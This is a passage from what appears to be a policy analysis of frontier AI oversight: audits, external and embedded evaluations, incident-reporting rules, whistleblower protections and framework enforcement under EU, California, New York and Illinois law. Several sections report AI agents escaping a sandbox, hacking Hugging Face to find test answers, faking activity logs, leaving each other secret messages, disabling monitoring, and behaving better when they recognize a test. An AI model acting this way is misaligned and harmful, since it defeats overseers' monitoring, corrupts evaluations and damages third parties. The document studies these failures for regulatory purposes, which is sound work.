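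If the call and the tests each take 20 business days, a signatory needs at least eight weeks for both. A call issued three weeks before the planned release would therefore be good evidence that the search wasn't serious.

The AI Office would have to ask for the terms of the company's offer as well as the timetable, because dates alone don't show whether the offer was reasonable. If every evaluator turns down an unpaid contract that forbids publication, the company has literally failed to appoint one. But the Code must be read in light of its purpose, so a court would probably not let the company benefit from a failure it caused.

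### Audits that fell out of the state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties and how far it involved them. If the developer names an evaluator, a journalist could at least ask that evaluator whether the description is true.

California's SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits, and Governor Newsom didn't object to them in his veto message. Legislators also planned audits for SB 53 but later dropped them. EPIC, a privacy organization, notes that SB 53 lost several testing and safety requirements.

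The audit duty was most likely cut because of opposition from the industry, which also led to other cuts. The shortage of qualified auditors probably made the duty harder to defend, even with its late start date. Without the duty, far fewer people had a reason to become auditors.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois took up the idea of outside audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely tracking the definitions and structure of the two earlier state laws. The audit is the main difference, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds that it has "no analog in California or New York law". The state attorney general can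 seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for later ones.

The details here come from the engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that had passed one chamber. Its core duty matches the words that DLA Piper (2026) quotes from the signed law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

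The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything it has published under the act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the information reviewed, so readers can judge how much the auditor saw.

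Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the engrossed text allows redactions even then, so the auditor may know more about the company than the officials who enforce the law.

Even with these limits, the audit requires someone outside the company to establish whether it followed its framework, and the result becomes public. The Illinois framework covers the same ten topics as California's, so a developer will probably use one document for both. An Illinois audit could then give a California official good evidence about a framework that California cannot have audited under SB 53.

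### California's registry and verification organizations

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on outside assessors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the first, which creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. This probably includes a voluntary audit of the controls behind a company's SB 53 framework.

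A registered auditor can't assess its own work or assign the audit to someone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor must disclose gaps in its evidence and access in its report, and keep the supporting records for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. The auditor delivers the report to the company it audited, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

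AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require any frontier developer to hire one. The bill still has some value, because a later legislature that added an audit duty to SB 53 could rely on an already regulated profession.

The second law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. According to Senator McNerney's office, the scheme is voluntary, takes effect on 1 January and operates under the state's Government Operations Agency. The office says the law enacts one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert group on frontier models.

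Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harms from a model or application that a private body had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but a victim could have lost the right to compensation because of a certifier's mistake. By July 2026, according to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill was about a state commission on AI standards and safety. A voluntary scheme avoids trading immunity for certification, but the developers with the weakest safety work are the least likely to volunteer.

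### Auditing the company and evaluating the model

An audit of the Illinois kind checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an external evaluation under the Code tests what the model can do. In the hacking example, an auditor could confirm that the company ran all 100 tasks, that the right manager approved the results and that the framework required nothing more, but might not notice that the tasks were too easy. An evaluator could show that the model can break into well-defended networks, but would not know from that whether the company had kept its promise to restrict access to the model.

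The Illinois audit might include something like an evaluation, because it covers compliance with all of section 10 of the engrossed bill, which also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that she has to test whether a published result is true. But the bill gives her access to "materials" and doesn't mention the model, so a company might refuse to let her run tests on it.

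| | Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's task | Test the model for each systemic risk | None required | Audit compliance every year from 2028 | None required, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Independence rule | No financial, operational or management dependence | None | No financial interest; fee can't depend on findings | No interest likely to impair objectivity |
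| Access | The model, with fewest safeguards where appropriate; data; time | None | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | Auditor must report gaps in access |
| Who gets the result | AI Office | Public reads the developer's account of any outside work | Public and state officials, redacted | The company |

An auditor measures the company against its own rules and an outside evaluator measures what the model can do, but neither can complete the adequacy check, because someone still has to decide how much danger to accept. A good evaluation makes that decision better informed, so the state laws' lack of an evaluation duty matters more than their lack of an audit duty for judging whether a model is safe.

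### How far to trust an outside test

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to hope for a low score, but faces the same scientific problems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was one of the Code's vice-chairs, says in the same report that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation that affect the final result.

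These comments suggest that external validity is the hardest of the Code's rules to satisfy. Tests are still useful, because some results are much stronger evidence than others. A model that breaks into a realistic network clearly has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. An outside test therefore deserves more trust when it finds a danger than when it finds none.

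Models can also recognize that they are in a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organization's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behavior. Suppose a model would break an important rule in 4% of real tasks, but recognizes 75% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it treats the rest like real tasks, testers will observe a rate of

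0.25 × 4% = 1%

Running ten times as many tests would measure the 1% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 4%. Using outside testers doesn't help either, since the model can recognize their tests as easily as the developer's. Testers can make tests more realistic, read the model's chain of thought for signs that it is treating a task as a possible test, or study its behavior in records of actual use. The last requires much deeper access to the company.

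Apollo Research argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It notes that until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise months earlier, when the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo argues that final-version testing could not have caught this.

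The argument also points to a weakness in the Code. The Code requires external evaluation as part of the full assessment, which a signatory might complete just before release. Earlier checks during development can be automated tests run by the company's own staff. An outside evaluator could therefore have good access and plenty of time but start after the most dangerous period had passed.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

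In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, both companies and other leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September and signed by more than 100 people, tried to define in advance what would make such an arrangement credible. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, be open about their methods and access, and have no other significant commercial business with the company. It also asks developers to use several organizations and let them publish their disagreements.

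Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with the letter because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic financially, so it could conceivably pass the Code's independence test, but it would fail the letter's.

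OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. Where the length of their work is public, it is longer than the Code's example of 20 business days. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, about 30 business days, and Apollo's team will stay for four months.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Published scale or access |
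|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
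| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Researchers embedded mainly to advise OpenAI's staff |

Critics quickly pointed to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

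Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Under the terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

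That right to describe the gaps is valuable because a reader who knows that Apollo asked for confirmation and didn't get it can discount the result, whereas a company's own summary might never mention the request. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would suit all three regimes, because their documents contain many such claims. For now, though, the companies choose the assessors, agree the scope and can end a voluntary program, so such a program can't replace a legal duty.

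Much of what an embedded evaluator can learn also depends on whether employees will talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Neither the Code's list of access rights nor the Illinois bill gives an evaluator or auditor the right to interview employees in private.

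## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer plans its own tests and writes its own reports, but it doesn't choose when something goes wrong or fully control what its employees notice. Accidents and insiders can therefore provide evidence against its risk forecast that another published summary can't.

A short calculation shows how much one event can reveal. Suppose a company puts the chance that one of its models escapes from a test environment in a given year at 1%. An official thinks the company is probably right, but gives a 10% chance to a rival estimate of 30%. If an escape then happens, the probability that the rival estimate is the right one becomes

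(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

A year without an escape would only lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%. One incident can overturn a reassuring forecast, but only if the official hears about it.

### The four kinds of incident in the state laws

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same four:

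1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

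The first and third kinds require only one injured person, and the injury needn't be serious. Property damage doesn't count for either, however large. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the event would not be of the third kind. It probably wouldn't be of the second kind either, because the natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialized only when the harm passes 50 casualties or $1 billion. However, a court could conceivably include smaller harms from a risk that might have been catastrophic.

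The injury condition can also delay a report until it is of little use. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them in November to attack a hospital, where a patient dies. Even if the developer discovers the theft within a week, SB 53 doesn't require a report until November. Unless another law requires the company to tell them sooner, officials who could have warned hospitals may not know about the theft for eight months.

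Only the fourth kind requires no harm, so it is the only one likely to give officials a warning. The exclusion for evaluations makes sense because testers often try to get a model to deceive them, and a company that had to report every time the model did might run fewer of these tests. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply, because the developer has to judge how much the event has changed the risk to know whether it must report it.

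### Deadlines and what a report contains

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident differently, as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Code adds reporting deadlines for signatories that vary with the type of harm.

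| Event | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days |
| New York: critical safety incident | Determining that one has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| Both states: incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
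| Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | The same | 5 days |
| Code: death of a person | The same | 10 days |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | The same | 15 days |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company notices strange logs on 1 March, has enough evidence on 4 March for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, and formally concludes on 20 March that one did. New York's deadline is 7 March. California's is 19 March if the company "discovered" the incident on 4 March, but the company could argue that it only did so on 20 March, which would move the deadline to 4 April. New York's wording makes it harder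 to gain time by investigating slowly, because an official with the company's emails could work out when it had enough facts, whatever date its managers chose for their conclusion.

Neither state requires a long report. The form must have room for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

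Signatories of the Code must provide much more. Their first report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which identifies the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to those outputs. If the Model Report claimed that a filter would block a certain kind of request, and the analysis shows that the filter missed a hundred of them, the AI Office can see that the claim was wrong. California officials could not make that comparison if they had only a short and plain statement.

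Both states may also let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's statute allows the substitution even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state, so incidents could be reported to New York but not to California.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

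The best-known incident so far shows how difficult these definitions are to apply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

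The results below are a reading of the texts, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Trigger | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States: weight theft that causes injury | Missed | No known theft of weights and no known injury |
| States: harm from a catastrophic risk | Missed | Losses appear to have been far below $1 billion |
| States: loss of control that causes injury | Missed | The agents escaped control, but there was no known injury |
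| States: deception of the developer | Arguable | Agents faked logs, but the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |
| EU: serious incident | Arguable | The agents attacked another company, but the Act's listed harms are uncertain |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written shortly after OpenAI's announcement, found doubt about every part of the deception trigger. For example, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. METR's investigation in late August largely removed that doubt. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition, and it weakens the monitoring developers rely on.

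SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than some accounts suggest. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could answer that covering one's tracks is part of hacking. That is a fair argument about covering tracks on the targets inside the test, but a weak one about doing so in OpenAI's own logs.

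The remaining condition is that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost any improvement in a model increases the harm its actions could do, and that the break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of a disaster on the scale the statute describes.

Yet the condition is about risk, so the small loss doesn't settle whether it was met. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had previously assumed that its test environment would contain the agents and its monitoring would detect an escape, the incident showed that the risk was higher than it had thought. The statute doesn't specify a baseline, so OpenAI could argue that the flaw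 existed all along and the incident only revealed the risk. But a reporting duty that excluded newly revealed risks would serve little purpose. On the evidence available after August, the case for reporting seems somewhat stronger than the case against.

California's officials have taken the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His statement was not a formal ruling, and he made it before METR published its findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why faked logs did not meet the deception trigger.

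One of the models was unreleased, but that makes little difference under state law. Both statutes define a frontier model by its training compute, and their reporting forms cover whether an incident involved internal use, so legislators clearly expected some incidents before release. A model still in training could fall outside the definition until it passes 10^26 operations.

Release matters more in the EU because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on that market in July, its involvement could bring the incident within the rules, although OpenAI might argue that the unreleased model carried out the important steps. The Code's five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list a cyberattack by itself, so the AI Office would have to identify a listed harm, such as serious harm to property or a breach of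 data protection law. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The reporting duty already applied to new models in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

If OpenAI had a duty to report and knew what had happened by 21 July, its deadline was no later than 26 July under the Code (five days) and 5 August under California's law (fifteen days). New York's law was not yet in force.

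There is no public record of a report to the Office of Emergency Services or the AI Office, though a confidential one could exist. KQED, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't identify them. Hugging Face could also have used California's public reporting form, but it would not have had access to OpenAI's internal logs, which could support the deception trigger.

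### What officials learned later

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

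These are allegations, and press accounts describe the claims as unfair competition and public nuisance. But if the figure of 80 is right, the state had to open an investigation to learn of many events that its incident reporting system had apparently not revealed. The office told reporters that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This seems to conflict with the other state office's view in August, although a catastrophic risk must be material as well as foreseeable.

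One later event resembles the deception trigger more closely than the Hugging Face break-in does. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an early October disclosure in which OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If "internally deployed" has its usual meaning of ordinary work inside the company, these agents were not being tested for deception. The state would still have to show that they used deception and that the event demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

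Companies have been slow to volunteer such information. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise covers more than the state laws do, but OpenAI can withdraw it.

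### Public figures on incidents

No authority appears to have published how many reports it has received. The California Office of Emergency Services' page on its reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how developers and the public can submit reports confidentially but gives no figures. The office must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, and New York's DIGIT from 1 January 2028. Neither the AI Act's article on these models nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish incident statistics.

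California's report will give the legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because so few companies build these models. If the report mentioned a case in which AI agents disabled a company's monitoring, most readers would guess which company. The office must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, so it may publish little more than the number of incidents.

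Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that the events fell just outside the definition, or that companies failed to report them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Legislators will have the same difficulty with the first annual report unless it also describes how the office looked for unreported incidents.

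### Near misses and too many reports

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the state laws ask for information too late. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that the government would probably hear about anyway. The fourth requires a judgment about deception and risk that often takes a full investigation, even though a report is meant to supply the facts for that investigation. They would require developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures.

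Aviation and medicine have long collected near misses, because they happen more often than disasters and so produce usable numbers. Take the state's figure of 80 losses of control and suppose that none of them injured anyone. By the rule of thumb from the example of fifty models without a disaster, the chance of an injury in each such event could still be as high as

3 ÷ 80 ≈ 4%

at 95% confidence. The 80 events surely weren't all alike, but the figure puts a rough upper limit on a danger that officials could otherwise only guess at, and they can't calculate it if companies needn't report the events.

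The objection to a wider duty is that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a week and its monitoring software flags one in a thousand. If each flag required a report, and an official spent half an hour on each, one company would create 500 hours of work a week, or about twelve full-time jobs. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report a developer submits, so it couldn't ignore the trivial ones. Companies might also monitor less carefully, since they wouldn't have to report what they hadn't found.

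This is a good argument against reporting every flag separately, but not against collecting near misses in other ways. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports in which companies may group events and leave out names, with urgent notice only for the most severe events. If a quick report would interfere with stopping the harm, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reports by doing fewer assessments. An official could read a monthly table of escapes, disabled alerts and attempted thefts in an hour or two, and a sudden rise in any column would give her a reason to ask for the logs.

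OpenAI itself has asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until the legislature acts, officials will depend on investigations, voluntary disclosure and employees who decide to speak.

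### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the team that monitors a company's agents would normally qualify, but an engineer who works on a shopping feature and happens to see alarming logs from those agents probably wouldn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

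For whistleblower protection, California's Labor Code defines a critical safety incident slightly more widely than the rules on incident reports do. Theft of a model's weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt, and the model doesn't have to be above the compute threshold. A company may therefore have to protect employees who manage a risk when they report it, even if the company doesn't have to report the same event itself.

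A covered employee can disclose that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to be right. This standard helps in a case like Hugging Face, where lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report. The company may not retaliate against her for the disclosure, or use a policy or contract to prevent it.

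Under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, a covered employee's protection depends on whom she tells. The listed recipients are the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so the chapter doesn't clearly protect the conduct at issue in the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed two employees for how they communicated with evaluators. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports.

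Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously and in good faith. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused of wrongdoing, which would make it difficult for a director to claim later that they hadn't been told. Because the company must give covered employees a clear notice of their rights, an outsider can check that the channel exists, but usually can't check whether the company handles reports fairly.

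The burden of proof favors a covered employee who sues over retaliation. Suppose a safety researcher tells the attorney general that her company hid a reportable incident, and loses her job two weeks later. She must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague complaint about her performance, written after the disclosure, would probably not be enough. She can also ask the court to halt the retaliation while the case continues, and to award her lawyer's fees if she wins.

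Employees outside the definition can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, when they report violations of SB 53. But because section 1102.5 concerns breaches of the law, it may not protect them when they report a danger that is serious but legal. SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so a company might follow a weak framework exactly and still endanger the public. Covered employees can report such a danger under the new chapter.

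From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about disclosures by covered employees. Comparing it with the incident figures could be useful. If employees reported six incidents in a year and companies reported none, the state would have good reason to look into the difference.

### New York and the EU

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's new whistleblower chapter. It doesn't define covered employees, require an anonymous channel or provide for reports on what employees disclose. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, and in that respect is wider than California's chapter. But workers have to work out for themselves how to reach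 an official, and a company doesn't violate the RAISE Act by discouraging internal complaints.

Starting on 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, trainees and former employees, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They may go to the authorities without telling the company first. They may also go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. California's list includes neither of these grounds for going public.

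If a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the directive requires the employer to prove that the harm was not retaliation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, but each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Since November 2025, the AI Office has also run an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act.

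The directive is weaker than SB 53 on dangers that break no rule, because it covers only breaches of EU law. The Code partly fills this gap. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a signatory that left one out wouldn't automatically be in breach. The directive also takes effect through the national laws of the member states, so an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office an anonymous tip but would probably have to rely on Californian law for protection if her employer found out.

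## Holding developers to their own frameworks and statements

California and New York require large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbid them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can breach either duty even if it has filed every document on time. An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 may therefore be reporting that her company broke a commitment in its own framework. How much the duty to follow a framework requires depends mostly on what the company chose to promise.

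### The two duties and the good-faith exception

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The "comply with" requirement lets the state enforce a company's own policy. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses the same words.

The rule on statements applies more widely. It bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or followed their framework. Neither law limits the rule to the documents it requires, so the rule plausibly covers blog posts, interviews and testimony to a legislature.

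There is an exception for a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold. Suppose that three companies each announce that outside testers found no serious biological risk in a new model, and that all three are wrong:

- At Company A, executives had read the testers' report, which warned of a serious risk. They did not act in good faith.
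- At Company B, executives believed the announcement, but nobody had opened the report. They acted in good faith but not reasonably.
- At Company C, executives relied on a signed conclusion that the testers later withdrew because of a software bug. The exception probably protects them.

The exception doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework. If a framework requires an outside test and a manager forgets to arrange it, the company has violated its framework, even if the mistake was honest. Honesty may still affect the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

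### What the state would have to prove

In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. To show that a company broke its framework, the state's lawyers would need to establish four things:

1. *The document.* The text was the company's framework on the day in question and applied to the model.
2. *The promise.* Its words required the company to do something, or not to do it, in the circumstances.
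3. *The conduct.* The company did or failed to do a particular thing, as logs, emails, contracts or witnesses can show.
4. *The gap.* The conduct fell short of the promise.

A developer that skips a test it committed to run is in breach even if the model turns out to be harmless. Regulators would not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the developer meant to break its word.

In a case about a statement, the state must first establish what the company said and that it concerned a subject the statute covers. It must then show that the statement was materially false or misleading. Courts in other areas of law usually treat information as material if it would have mattered to a reasonable person's decision.

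Suppose a company's risk tier starts when 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help. The company runs the test twice, gets 22% and 36%, and publishes this sentence: "In our test, 22% of novices succeeded, which is below our threshold." The sentence is accurate, but readers would wrongly conclude that the evidence put the model below the tier. The omission is probably material, because the second result would have put the model in a tier that requires stronger safeguards. Omitting a second result of 23% would not have mattered, because both results would have been below the threshold.

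Statements of opinion are harder to challenge than statements of fact. If a company writes that it "believes the risk is low", the state would have to show that the company's managers didn't believe this, that they had no reasonable basis for it, or that the sentence misled readers about the evidence.

### A precise promise and a vague one

How easy it is to prove a breach depends heavily on how the promise is worded. The table compares two invented promises, each made by a company that releases its model on 1 June.

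| What the state must show | "No release above tier 2 without an outside test" | "We apply appropriate safeguards" |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A test must come before release | The company applies some safeguards, which it selects |
| Conduct | Tier assessment, release date, tester's contract and report | Every safeguard on the model, and the reasons for it |
| Gap | The model was in tier 3, and the outside test began on 20 June | Experts convince a court that the safeguards were not appropriate |
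| Likely defense | The model was only in tier 2 | Experts disagree about what is appropriate |

With the precise promise, a lawyer could prove most of the case from dates. The tier is the weak point because the company carries out the assessment. If the framework defines tier 3 by a test score, the state can compare the score with the definition, but if tier 3 means "substantial help to attackers", the two sides would argue over "substantial" just as they would have argued over "appropriate".

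A company that released a dangerous model with no safeguards at all would surely break even the vague promise. But the state would struggle to win a case over a wide range of conduct between that extreme and good practice.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group said OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

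OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the model as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the thresholds in all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

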